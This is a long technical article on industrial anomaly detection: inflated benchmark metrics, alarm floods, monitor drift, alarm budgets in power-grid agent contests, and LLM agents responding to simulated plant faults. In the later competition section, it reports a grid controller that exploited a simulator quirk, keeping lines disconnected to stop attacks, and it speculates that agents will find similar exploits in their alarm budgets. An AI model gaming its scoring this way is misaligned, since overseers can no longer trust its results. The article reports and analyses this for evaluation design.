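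There is a sensible reason for this. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that in a power plant it matters whether the detector caught the anomaly, and hardly matters how many times its score crossed the threshold. An operator needs one alarm for an attack, not 600. But one lucky flag earns credit for the whole attack, while a false flag counts as an error at only one moment.

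Suppose a recording of a plant has 9,000 normal seconds and one attack lasting 1,000 seconds. A program with no access to the plant's data flags 1% of all seconds at random.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked seconds counted as flagged | 10 | 1,000 |
| Normal seconds flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 92% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

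The program would give the operator 90 false flags in two and a half hours, or six every ten minutes, and would not make the plant any safer. By a similar calculation, it would also score about 0.96 on SWaT. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can get a near-perfect F1 this way, as Lyu recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026).

Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. In an example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 score for the same output from 0.32 to 0.85. Older scores that rely on point adjustment are best treated as only of historical interest, as are some that don't rely on it. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined detectors with reported performance above 99% and found that they did not generalise well to types of attack left out of their training.

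*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes two stricter rules that researchers have proposed. One gives credit only if the detector flags the attack within a set time of its start, and the other requires it to flag a minimum share of the attack. Lyu tested several replacement measures with random detectors and found that a random detector could not easily score well on any of them with a single try. On some, it could easily score well by reporting the best of several tries, in one case the best of only three. A supplier who tries many thresholds on a test recording and reports the best result gains the same advantage, even unintentionally.

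### From an F1 score to a shift's alarms

*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) presents a small neural network that reached an F1 of 0.983 on SWaT, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 for two earlier detectors. It also gives the full counts, which many papers do not. The network wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal ten-reading sequences and missed 108 of 13,495 anomalous ones.

The false-positive rate is therefore 342 ÷ 16,496, or 2.1%. If the network scored a new sequence every second, a quiet 12-hour shift would contain

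2.1% × 43,200 ≈ 900 false flags

or about 12 every ten minutes, which is above the usual marker for an alarm flood. The number of alarms could be much lower, because overlapping sequences share readings and one odd reading can affect ten sequences in a row. If all the false flags came in runs of ten and the system merged each run, the operator would get about 90 alarms a shift. At five minutes per check, even those would take seven and a half hours.

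The network's precision on the test was 97.5%, but 45% of the test sequences were anomalous. In a plant with one hour-long fault a month, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%, counted by the second. Counted by event, there would be more than 5,000 false alarms for each real fault, even after merging alarms.

*Ti-iLSTM* argues that in safety-critical monitoring, avoiding misses matters more than avoiding false positives. That would be right if someone could check every flag, but an operator who received 90 flags a shift from a single detector would soon miss faults that it had correctly flagged.

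A control room needs four figures, and the published counts can supply only one of them.

| What the control room needs | What the counts show |
|---|---|
| False alarms per shift | About 90 to 900, depending on how the flags cluster |
| Attacks caught | Unknown, because the 108 misses could be spread over many attacks or make up all of a short one |
| Delay to detection | Unknown, because the counts contain no times |
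| Alarms per attack | Unknown, because the counts do not show which flags were consecutive |

Scores that count individual moments are especially misleading when attacks are long. SWaT's attacks add up to about 15 hours, and one of them, a disruption of the filtration stage, lasted ten hours. A detector that caught only this attack and raised no false alarms would have a recall of about 66% and an F1 of about 0.79. Scored by event, it would have caught one of the 35 attacks. It would also have flagged the same problem once a second, up to 36,000 times, unless repeated flags were merged.

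Papers on these detectors usually leave out false alarms per shift, alarms per event and often the delay. The article on the Bristol study reports that two detectors used together caught all but one of the 41 attacks. It says one of them raised more false positives but doesn't give a number, so readers can't tell whether an operator could tolerate using the pair. Papers are also hard to compare because they count different things. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that scores for single readings and for windows of readings use different units.

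*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) is an example of better reporting. It gives the average time between false alarms and the average delay to detection for 11 methods, on SWaT and other data. Dividing the length of a shift by the time between false alarms gives the average number of false alarms per shift, and the delay shows how soon after a problem starts the operator would hear of it.

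### When normal operation changes

A threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only while the plant behaves as it did in the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does Detection Fail?* with five detectors on SWaT and two other test systems, without point adjustment. They converted each detector's errors to a common score and set the threshold so that 1% of the scores from normal training data exceeded it.

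On SWaT's later days, the scores of four of the five detectors exceeded the threshold during 78% to 80% of normal moments. An alarm set at that threshold would be on for about nine and a half hours of a 12-hour shift with nothing wrong. The fifth detector, GeCo, which automatically builds a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3% of normal moments, or about nine minutes a shift.

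The plant's normal behaviour had changed only days after the four detectors learned it. Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical cause. One detector's errors during normal operation grew gradually over the SWaT recording but rose in a single step on WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university. Fouling or an ageing sensor might cause a gradual rise, while a repair or a changed setting could cause a step.

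One remedy is to keep updating what the detector treats as normal. Shi and colleagues did this every hour using 12 hours of recent data, pausing when alarms became frequent. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment, which is 50% for guessing. On WADI, this probability rose by 20 to 34 percentage points for three detectors. On SWaT, updating clearly helped only one of the four drifting detectors, and GeCo's result fell from 89% to 52%. This is probably because the ten-hour attack lasted long enough to be treated as normal. In a working plant, a slow leak or a valve left shut could come to be treated as normal in the same way.

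Updating only the detectors whose normal errors had clearly shifted worked better on average than updating all of them or none. In a small trial on a batch process, however, updating improved results on only five of the 17 recordings with such a shift.

Unlike an automatic rule, engineers know when planned maintenance has changed the plant and can inspect it before declaring it normal. They could therefore retrain the monitor once, on data from after the work, instead of letting it adapt continuously. The detectors on SWaT learned from about a week of data, so the monitor might be unreliable for a similar period. The control room should show it as out of service during that time, because an absence of alarms would be weak evidence that the plant is normal.

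Several detectors can agree on a false alarm when a plant changes operating mode. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) checked what had happened on dates when many detectors raised the same false alarm in data from a nuclear site. Two of the dates coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, so a monitor connected to the shutdown schedule could have labelled those alarms accordingly. On another date, high river flow and a spring tide made clogging likely, and staff may have acted in time to prevent an emergency shutdown. If so, the detectors were right to raise the alarm, even though it was counted as false.

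Experiments on test recordings also leave out problems that a live monitor has to handle. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* removes the first six hours of SWaT's data, when the plant was starting up, and excludes the chemical analysers because their readings drift so much. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but accidents often happen during startups, and the sensor in the reverse-osmosis attack was a chemical analyser. For WADI, the same paper fills short gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. A live monitor can't do this because the next reading has not arrived. If it repeats the last value instead, the gap looks like a frozen sensor.

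In Blakely's comparison, the older statistical detectors caught six of seven kinds of simulated disturbance every time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On data from a real test facility, detection rates fell by different amounts for different detectors, and the neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator still tended to rank high on the real data, but results on the simulator did not predict how often each would fire. A published comparison can therefore help plant staff choose which detector to try, but they still have to count the alarms it raises on their own system.

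### What practitioners find hard about alarms

People who deal with alarms want help with more than detection. In 2025, Fung and colleagues published interviews with 18 practitioners, who described three kinds of work: raising alarms when something is abnormal, coordinating the response, and analysing past data to improve the alarm rules. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, according to the researchers' poster *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, so the study is only partial evidence of what control-room operators think.

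The interviewees often struggled to diagnose alerts, probably in part because many alerts carry too little information. In Fung and colleagues' earlier survey of seven practitioners, some said that alerts lacked the data and context needed to trace a cause. A more sensitive detector makes this worse because it produces more alerts and tends to produce them earlier, when there is less evidence to diagnose them with.

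The interviews also help explain why few plants use AI for this work. Many collect limited data, and a plant that doesn't store its sensor readings has nothing to train a detector on. Practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology, and the poster also lists regulatory requirements and technical capability as obstacles. Distrust seems reasonable when a supplier can quote an F1 of 0.98 for a detector that would raise 90 false alarms a shift. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how the model works before they rely on it.

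### Whether explanations name the right component

Attribution methods, which rank the components behind a flag, looked accurate in earlier studies, but those studies tested very few attacks. In one, the method identified the right component in eight of ten attacks, and another tested only two attacks. Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations from SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant, and found that the top-ranked component was usually wrong. With three types of neural network, the manipulated component was among the first five in 55% to 63% of the cases the network detected, and among the first ten in 66% to 72%.

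Much of the difficulty comes from timing. Immediately after an attack starts, most of the data the network analyses is still normal. A few minutes later, the rest of the plant has reacted, and many healthy components look abnormal too. The best moment is in between, but one of the networks made only 10 of its 103 detections in that period, with 52 earlier and 41 later.

The type of component also matters. Simply ranking components by prediction error worked better for sensors, while more elaborate methods worked better for actuators with a continuous setting. The elaborate methods did worst on devices with only a few states, such as a valve that is either open or shut. A combination of three methods beat each of them alone and was most accurate 25 to 50 seconds after the flag.

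A monitor could therefore flag an anomaly at once and wait half a minute before naming any components. The delay would do little harm in most processes, and the operator would be less likely to fix on a wrong answer, as the staff at Marshall did with column separation.

The seven practitioners in the survey rated hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). They gave 4.1 to a list of five components that left out the right one 10% of the time, but only 1.6 if it did so half the time. Current methods fall between these two cases, and ratings at roughly the accuracy of the combined method ranged from 2.0 for a list of two components to 3.1 for a list of 20. A list of all 34 components, which always included the right one, scored 2.4. Seven people are too few for the exact values to matter, but they apparently preferred a longer list to a short one that was often wrong.

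Some of the methods ranked the manipulated component about as well for attacks the detector missed as for those it caught. These rankings don't help an operator who never gets a flag, but an engineer could use them to investigate an incident afterwards.

### A silent trial before the first alarm

A plant can find out most of what the benchmarks omit by running the monitor on live data without showing its flags to operators. During this silent trial, operators have no extra work and don't learn to ignore the monitor while engineers are still adjusting it.

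Engineers should fix the model, the threshold and the rule for merging flags before the trial begins. If they change any of these, they should restart the count, or they will be reporting the best of several tries. They should also count the flags the detector actually raises instead of assuming the threshold produces the intended rate. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal moments flagged 2.2%.

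During the trial, the monitor's flags should be hidden from the operator but reviewed by an engineer at least once a day, because one of them might reveal a real danger and because the evidence for judging a flag soon disappears. The engineer can sort them into real faults, harmless events such as maintenance, and flags with no identifiable cause. *99% False Positives*, a study of computer security staff, found that most supposed false positives were true alarms with a legitimate explanation. A plant can often prevent flags on harmless events by giving the monitor the maintenance schedule or the operating mode, but flags with no identifiable cause require a stricter threshold or a better model.

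The trial should produce these figures:

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per shift | Count merged flags with no fault behind them, and report the worst shift as well as the average |
| Faults caught | Compare the flags with maintenance records, ordinary alarms and operators' logs |
| Warning gained | Measure the time from the flag to the first ordinary alarm, and compare it with the time the operator needs to act |
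| Alarms per fault | Count the merged flags for each real fault |
| Checking time | Time the engineer on each flag |
| Component named | Record how often the list includes the component at fault |
| Time out of service | Add up the hours when the monitor had stopped or was waiting for retraining |

It is especially important to measure how much earlier a monitor warns the operator than the ordinary alarm does. A monitor that catches every fault two minutes after the ordinary alarm has perfect recall but only adds another message for the operator to read.

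The necessary length depends on what the plant wants to claim. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates that supporting a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 normal samples. The number comes from

0.99^299 ≈ 5%

which is the chance of seeing no false alarm in 299 samples if the true rate is 1%. Deng's samples are images of separate products. Consecutive seconds in a plant are not independent in this way, and 299 of them last only five minutes. Counting shifts makes more sense. If a monitor gets through 60 shifts, or 30 days, without a false alarm, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than one shift in 20 will have one. Even this holds only for conditions like those in the trial, so the trial should include a startup, a shutdown and some maintenance.

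Misses are much harder to measure because faults are rare. If three faults occur in three months and the monitor catches all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. Engineers therefore also have to test the monitor on recordings of past incidents and on artificial faults inserted into a copy of the live data. They should report these results separately, since a detector may do better on artificial faults than on real ones.

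A silent trial cannot show how operators will respond to flags or how long a busy operator will take to check one. If the trial's figures are good enough, the plant could next show the flags to operators in a training simulator, and then on one console during normal shifts. If an operator turns out to have 30 minutes to spare per shift and each flag takes five minutes to check, the operator can handle six flags per shift from all the plant's detectors combined.

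A monitor that raises too many false alarms for the control room can still be useful elsewhere. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built at the French electricity company EDF to find unusual patterns in the next day's production forecasts. It ranks the anomalies it finds and emails only the highest-ranked to a group of experts once a day. The designers can therefore control the length of the report, however much the scores drift. Like a maintenance list, such a report suits only problems that can wait until the next day.

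## A power-grid agent with a limited budget for calling the operator

Once a plant knows how many flags its operators can check in a shift, something has to choose which flags they get. AI agents made that choice themselves in a 2021 competition with 100 participants, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). The competition was part of a series started in 2019 by RTE, which runs France's transmission grid. Each agent controlled a simulated grid and could warn a simulated operator that its own control was likely to fail. Every warning used up part of a limited attention budget.

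### Three calls, then a 16-hour wait

The grid had 36 substations. Every five minutes the agent could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. The power then took other routes, and any line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload another. A week-long scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any demand went unmet.

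The budget worked as follows:

- Each alarm cost 1 unit.
- The agent regained 1.5 units a day, so it took 16 hours to earn another alarm.
- The budget could not exceed 3 units.
- An agent with less than 1 unit could not raise an alarm.

The agent also had to name one of three areas of the grid in each alarm. A week without a blackout earned the full 100 points. After a blackout, an alarm counted only if the agent had raised it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator needs time to study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. The agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm. Useless alarms used up budget but carried no points penalty. The alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

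The paper gives a formula in which points fall in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, but the scores it lists fit a squared penalty instead:

score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) ÷ 25)²] × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one, so a 20-minute warning for a wrong area scored about 43 points.

The cap is useful because an agent with a full budget gains nothing by waiting. It therefore loses little by raising an occasional alarm, but much more by using its last unit. However, a good warning reduced the budget as much as a useless one, although the theory of trust behind the contest holds that only useless warnings damage the relationship with the operator. The budget also didn't account for the operator's other work. No person received the alarms, and no response to an alarm could save the grid, so the contest tested whether agents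 could ration warnings but not whether the warnings would have helped anyone.

### How the best agents spent their budgets

The two leading agents avoided a blackout in the same number of weeks but differed in how they used alarms.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning, out of 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
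| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time unable to call | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |

When a line became overloaded, the winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve the overload. It used a neural network to predict how possible actions would affect the lines, then simulated the best candidates. It raised an alarm only if no sequence worked.

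The second agent used rules that reacted to overloads and disconnected lines, plus a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and allowed one if the estimate was above 70%. It did not plan ahead. In a typical week, it spent about 17 hours without enough budget to call the operator, compared with two and a half hours for the winner.

In one January scenario, the second agent raised its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner survived the same evening with a sequence of four actions. It failed near the end of that week, but by then it had saved enough budget for a valid warning.

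Late alarms were a bigger problem than running out of budget. Of the seven blackouts without a valid warning, six had an alarm only ten minutes beforehand, which was too late. Such failures often came right after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. To warn earlier, an agent would have needed to work out in advance which lines it could not safely lose. The agents were also poor at locating trouble. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, while guessing would have been right about three times.

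Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other controllers. The basic rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 with one that took corrective action. An improved rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, which raised the counts to 21 and 13. A passive controller's failures are easy to predict, so a supplier could report a high share of predicted failures simply because its controller is bad. A buyer should also ask for the number of failures.

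### Later competitions, to 2026

According to van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 edition focused on a low-carbon energy mix. Warnings became prominent again in 2023, but in a different form: an agent raised an alert when it might be unable to cope with the loss of a line within the next hour.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives default payoffs for these alerts, which the contest itself may have changed. After an attack on a line, the agent gets:

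| | Grid survives | Blackout within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert raised | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

If *p* is the chance of a blackout after an attack, an alert scores 3*p* − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − 11*p*. An alert therefore scores higher than silence when *p* is above one in seven. The software checks alerts only when an attack happens, so an agent loses nothing by leaving an alert on all day for a vulnerable line that nobody attacks. Such alerts work better as a standing list of weak points, which an operator can read when there is time, than as calls for attention.

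The agents' ability to warn the operator seems to have affected the ranking. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a contestant's own account, reports that its agent scored 64.96 points and the runner-up 64.11. The runner-up did slightly better on operating cost and much better on using renewable energy, but scored 49 on alerts, compared with 61 for Artelys. The published figures fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for alerts. Van der Sar and colleagues list Artelys second, so the final order is unclear.

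In 2026, AI4REALNET, a European research project, ran another edition. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that gave 80% of its weight to operation, 20% to low-carbon energy and none to warning an operator. The paper's controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks. A warning could have helped in the other 19, but the score gave an agent no incentive to issue one.

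Their controller also exploited a quirk of the simulation. The opponent called off an attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines was already disconnected, so the controller kept selected lines disconnected to prevent attacks. In 764 local runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this and warn that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the weakened grid. An agent scored on its use of an attention budget will probably find similar exploits. For example, it might learn to save its calls for failures that are easy to predict.

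Work on warnings continues outside the score. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation of the project's software, lists functions for predicting when a grid agent will fail and an interface that notifies operators of risks. But neither the 2023 payoffs nor the 2026 score includes an attention budget.

### What a call is worth

A budget limits the number of calls without settling which events should get them. The test for stopping a pipeline at Marshall can settle that too, with the interruption as the cost. Escalate when

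chance that the event is real × harm a timely response would avert > cost of the interruption

The formula includes only the harm that the operator can still prevent. If a blackout will happen whatever the operator does, a call averts nothing, however bad the blackout is. The threshold of one in seven comes from the same comparison. Warning of a real blackout gains 12 points and a needless alert loses 2, so an alert raises the expected score when 12*p* > 2(1 − *p*).

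Each call takes a few minutes of the operator's time. When the operator is busy, a call also keeps them from handling another event, and the loss rises to the value of handling the most important event they will now miss. For example, if three events arrive together and the operator has time for two, they will miss one.

| Event | Chance it is real | Harm averted if real | Expected harm averted |
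|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 units | 20 |
| B | 60% | 20 units | 12 |
| C | 90% | 5 units | 4.5 |

The agent should call the operator about A and B, which would avert a total of 32 units. Ranking by confidence would select B and C and avert only 16.5. A fourth event would have to score more than 12 to replace B.

Events usually arrive one at a time, so the agent must often decide whether to use its last call now or keep it. Suppose one call is left, B has just appeared, and an event like A might come before the budget recovers. Keeping the call is worth 20 units times the chance of such an event, ignoring smaller events that might use it later. The agent should use the call on B unless that chance is above 60%. If C had appeared instead, the limit would be 22.5%. A good agent therefore becomes choosier as its budget shrinks, and less choosy when its budget is about to recover.

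Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule of this form for a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The best policy defers a question when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the marginal loss from deferring, which includes the delay that another question causes for later ones. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account was essential when the experts fell behind, but made no difference when they could answer each question before the next arrived.

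If the budget is in minutes, the choice also depends on how long each check takes. Suppose A takes 20 minutes to check, B takes five and C takes one, and the operator has 25 minutes. Ranking by harm averted per minute would pick C and B first and leave 19 minutes, too few for A. With so few events, comparing whole combinations of checks is better, and it again gives A and B.

### Wrong probabilities and unknown harms

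The ranking in the example can stay the same despite fairly large errors in the estimates. A stays in the top two as long as its chance is above 0.45% or its harm is above 225 units, with the other estimate unchanged. But a chance of 2% is hard to verify. If it were really 0.2%, A would score only 2 and should lose its place to C. Ruling out a rate of 2% with 95% confidence would take 149 checks without a real event, or nearly three years at one check a week.

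Rationing also limits the evidence for correcting these estimates. Saketos and colleagues point out that their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it, so a type of case that looks safe after a few reviews may never be reviewed again. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of flag are real. The first five checks have a 59% chance of finding nothing, and a program that takes this result at face value will stop escalating that kind of flag, even though five empty checks are consistent with a true share as high as 45%. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm instead assumes the worst accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so poorly understood cases continue to reach an expert.

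This caution uses up many checks on grave events. Even after 100 empty checks, the true share could be 3%, and at 1,000 units of harm the event would score about 30 and still rank ahead of B. Having an engineer check a random sample of the withheld flags from each type may take less effort. A plant also gets evidence unavailable to Saketos and colleagues' system, because many unchecked faults eventually become obvious.

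A general anomaly score does not specify a consequence, so the rule cannot rank it. Engineers could assign the worst credible consequence for the equipment involved, but very large harm figures can outweigh everything else even when the probability is tiny. A 0.1% chance of averting a million units of harm scores 1,000. Whoever sets the harm figures effectively controls the operator's attention, and engineers have the same incentive to exaggerate the figures for their own equipment that filled Milford Haven's alarm list with high priorities. It would be safer for the rationalization team to assign each event to one of a few broad harm classes, perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 units, before any flags arrive.

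### Events with a shared cause, and evidence that comes later

Suppose two detectors on the same vessel both report event A. Each flag scores 20, so the two flags would use up both calls. The second call would add almost nothing because the operator would already be examining the vessel, and the 12 units from a call about B would be lost. The system should score incidents rather than individual flags, and recalculate the value of the remaining incidents after each call.

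Two flags can also be stronger evidence than one. If a fault has prior odds of one to 1,000 and a flag is 20 times as likely when the fault is present, one flag raises the chance of a fault to about 2%. A second flag from an independent instrument raises it to about 29%. If both detectors read the same faulty sensor, the chance stays near 2%. The program must therefore track which instruments each detector uses.

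Events that share a cause arrive close together, so a budget of operator calls that suits an average day may run out within minutes of a grid disturbance.

Waiting for more evidence can save calls. Suppose that in ten minutes, another reading will confirm 95% of real A events and clear 90% of the false ones. An agent that waits will call about A in only

2% × 95% + 98% × 10% = 11.7% of cases

It still averts 19 of the 20 units expected, and the chance that an escalated event is real rises to 16%. If only one call is left and B can also wait ten minutes, the agent can usually still use that call for B. In this example, waiting would be about as good as calling immediately even if the delay halved the harm the operator could avert.

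But the agent needs a limit on how long it waits to raise an alarm, based on the last moment when the operator can still act. The six alarms raised ten minutes before a blackout were probably justified by then, but they came too late to earn any points.

### Grave warnings that are mostly false

On average, events A and B will be real only 31% of the time, compared with 75% for B and C. The rule gets more value from the operator's time by sending more false alarms, but operators respond less to warnings that are usually false.

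Designers can include this by multiplying the expected harm averted by the chance that the operator acts. If operators responded to each type of warning about as often as it was real, A's value would fall from 20 to 0.4, B's to 7.2 and C's to about 4. The rule would then drop A, and a few grave events would go unreported because operators had stopped paying attention to that kind of warning.

A plant can probably reduce this loss of response. Fifty calls about events like A would take about four hours at five minutes each, and on average one of them would avert 1,000 units of harm. If the plant considers this worthwhile, it can tell operators beforehand that about one in 50 of these calls is real, and give the warning its own label and a short, specific check. It can judge operators by whether they completed the check instead of how often they found something. If no quick check exists, it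 may be better to wait for more evidence or install automatic protection.

### Limits on workload and on false discoveries

The rule so far assumes that the operator will judge correctly. Research on learning to defer, in which a program decides whether to handle a case itself or pass it to a person, drops this assumption. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train one model to classify cases and another to estimate how likely each expert is to be right. A third component then distributes the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. With two possible decisions, the gain from passing on a case is

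cost of an error × (chance the person is right − chance the program is right)

Calling the operator helps only if the operator would do better than the program, however serious the event. Assigning cases on this basis lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts. However, the component that assigns cases can compare many at once, which is harder in a control room because the next event is unknown.

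A person's accuracy may also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as depending on the work already done, and sets both a lower and an upper limit on workload. A lower limit could be useful in control rooms, where Marot and colleagues warn that operators who are never called can lose touch with the system and then have to intervene without knowing what is wrong.

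A different approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules that let users set a minimum precision without labelled examples, even when anomalies are very rare and consecutive readings depend on each other. Such rules would protect operators' trust, but they treat all true alarms as equally valuable.

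If at most 50% of alarms may be false, the system could not send A and B together, because 69% of such alarms would be false. It could send B and C, at 25%, or all three, at just over 49%. A system could therefore meet its target by adding a trivial but near-certain event to make room for a grave but doubtful one. The limit also doesn't cap the number of alarms, so a thousand true ones would satisfy it.

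False discovery control could still be useful within a class of events with similar consequences. A plant might require half of the alarms about minor events to be true, but only one in 50 of those about the gravest events. It could then use the expected-harm rule to divide the operator's time between classes.

### A grave event after the last call

In the 2021 contest, an agent with no budget could not call the operator, even if a blackout was minutes away. Saketos and colleagues' model similarly rules out deferral when the queue is full, so the language model's answer stands. These assumptions are convenient for a contest or a proof, but a control room should not copy them, because an operator busy with one problem can drop it for a more urgent one, and the harm from the interruption is finite.

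The budget should therefore be a price that rises as attention runs out, with no absolute limit for the gravest class of events. Ordinary alarms that have passed rationalization, and automatic shutdowns, should not depend on the AI monitor's budget at all. For the monitor's own flags, a plant could set this order in advance:

1. If the new event is worth more than the one the operator is checking, interrupt the operator and put the earlier event back in the queue.
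2. If the operator cannot take it, call a named second person, such as the shift supervisor.
3. If nobody confirms within the time available, take a predefined safe action.
4. Keep every withheld event on a visible list, with the time it arrived and the time by which someone has to act.

A refinery can often make a vessel safe by cutting its feed, but a power grid has no equivalent safe action, because disconnecting customers is part of the harm. The grid agent could instead hand over to a simpler controller with conservative settings. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a grid controller that switches to fallback control when its uncertainty indicates unfamiliar conditions, which improved compliance with the network's limits. Fallback control can help when the main controller is unreliable, but not when no available action will relieve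 the overload.

The fallback also has to be good at the cases that normally go to a person. Alves and colleagues criticise methods that train a program to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it then performs worst on the ones it was supposed to hand over. If the operator becomes unavailable, the program has to decide those cases itself. Engineers should therefore test the program, with the budget set to zero, on events it would normally escalate.

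The operator also needs to see that the budget has run out, since silence would otherwise look like a sign that nothing is wrong. A line such as "four events withheld, the most urgent due in 12 minutes" takes seconds to read, and the operator may decide to make time for one of the events.

Exceptions for grave events can gradually make the budget ineffective, because every engineer has a reason to put an event in the top class. The plant should count how often the monitor exceeds its budget and review each case. If the monitor exceeds it every week, either the top class is too broad or the control room needs another person.

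## AI agents that handle alarms, and official guidance on human oversight

Some AI agents respond to alarms themselves rather than just limiting calls to the operator. They diagnose a fault, start a pump or change a controller's target, and may clear the alarm before anyone has read it. In simulated plants, these agents have prevented many shutdowns and caused a few. The main trials had no human operator for the agent to call, so nobody knows whether a person taking over from a failing agent could have corrected the problem in time.

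### Twenty fault scenarios in a simulated acetone plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. The plant has 22 alarms, eight automatic controllers and 11 interlocks, which are automatic protective circuits. Six of the interlocks shut the plant down. The AI agents cannot bypass an interlock or change its limits.

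An agent handles a fault in five steps:

1. A statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with normal operation, and ranks those that deviate most.
2. A diagnosis program lists the most likely faults.
3. The software looks up the affected equipment in a map of the plant that links faults to symptoms and possible remedies.
4. A language model proposes up to three commands. It can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump, release hydrogen, turn on emergency cooling, or do nothing.
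5. A checking stage accepts or rejects the proposal. The model gets up to four attempts.

Each of the 20 test scenarios contained one to three faults. With no agent, 18 ended in a shutdown. The table shows how many ended in a shutdown with four language models and five kinds of check.

| Check on the proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond confirming that the command is valid | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
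| The same model, called again as a judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, hazards and procedures | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Three of the models prevented more than half of the shutdowns, whichever check was used. The smallest model, Llama, did much better with the fixed rules, possibly because they made it fill in a structured record that prompted it to act. Without the rules, it did nothing after any of the four single pump failures. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns could be due to chance.

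The success rates may also overstate what the agents contribute. In eight scenarios, starting a standby pump was the main remedy or an important part of it, and a fixed rule could do that without a language model. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the agents only with no response, so their results do not show how much the models add to such a rule.

The worst mistakes came from agents treating one symptom and ignoring the rest of the plant. In one run, the drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The controller then drew liquid out faster, and the plant shut down 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. In another run, an agent's repeated changes to feed and pressure caused a shutdown after the original fault had ended.

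These two failures came from a separate set of runs in which GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes. In those runs, the plant shut down in nine scenarios without a check, 11 with the judge, five with simulation, and five with fixed rules. A second opinion from the same model seems a weak safeguard, probably because both calls can make the same mistake.

All four models are small, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. But in some scenarios, none of the actions available to the agents could fix the problem, so a better model could not have fixed it either.

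### No command for calling a person

OperAItor's agents cannot call a person during a fault because their list of commands has no option for it. If the judge or the fixed rules reject all four attempts, the software sends no new command. An operator watching the plant would see the same thing if an agent had correctly chosen to do nothing. The only operator in these runs is simulated and resets interlocks once the faults are over.

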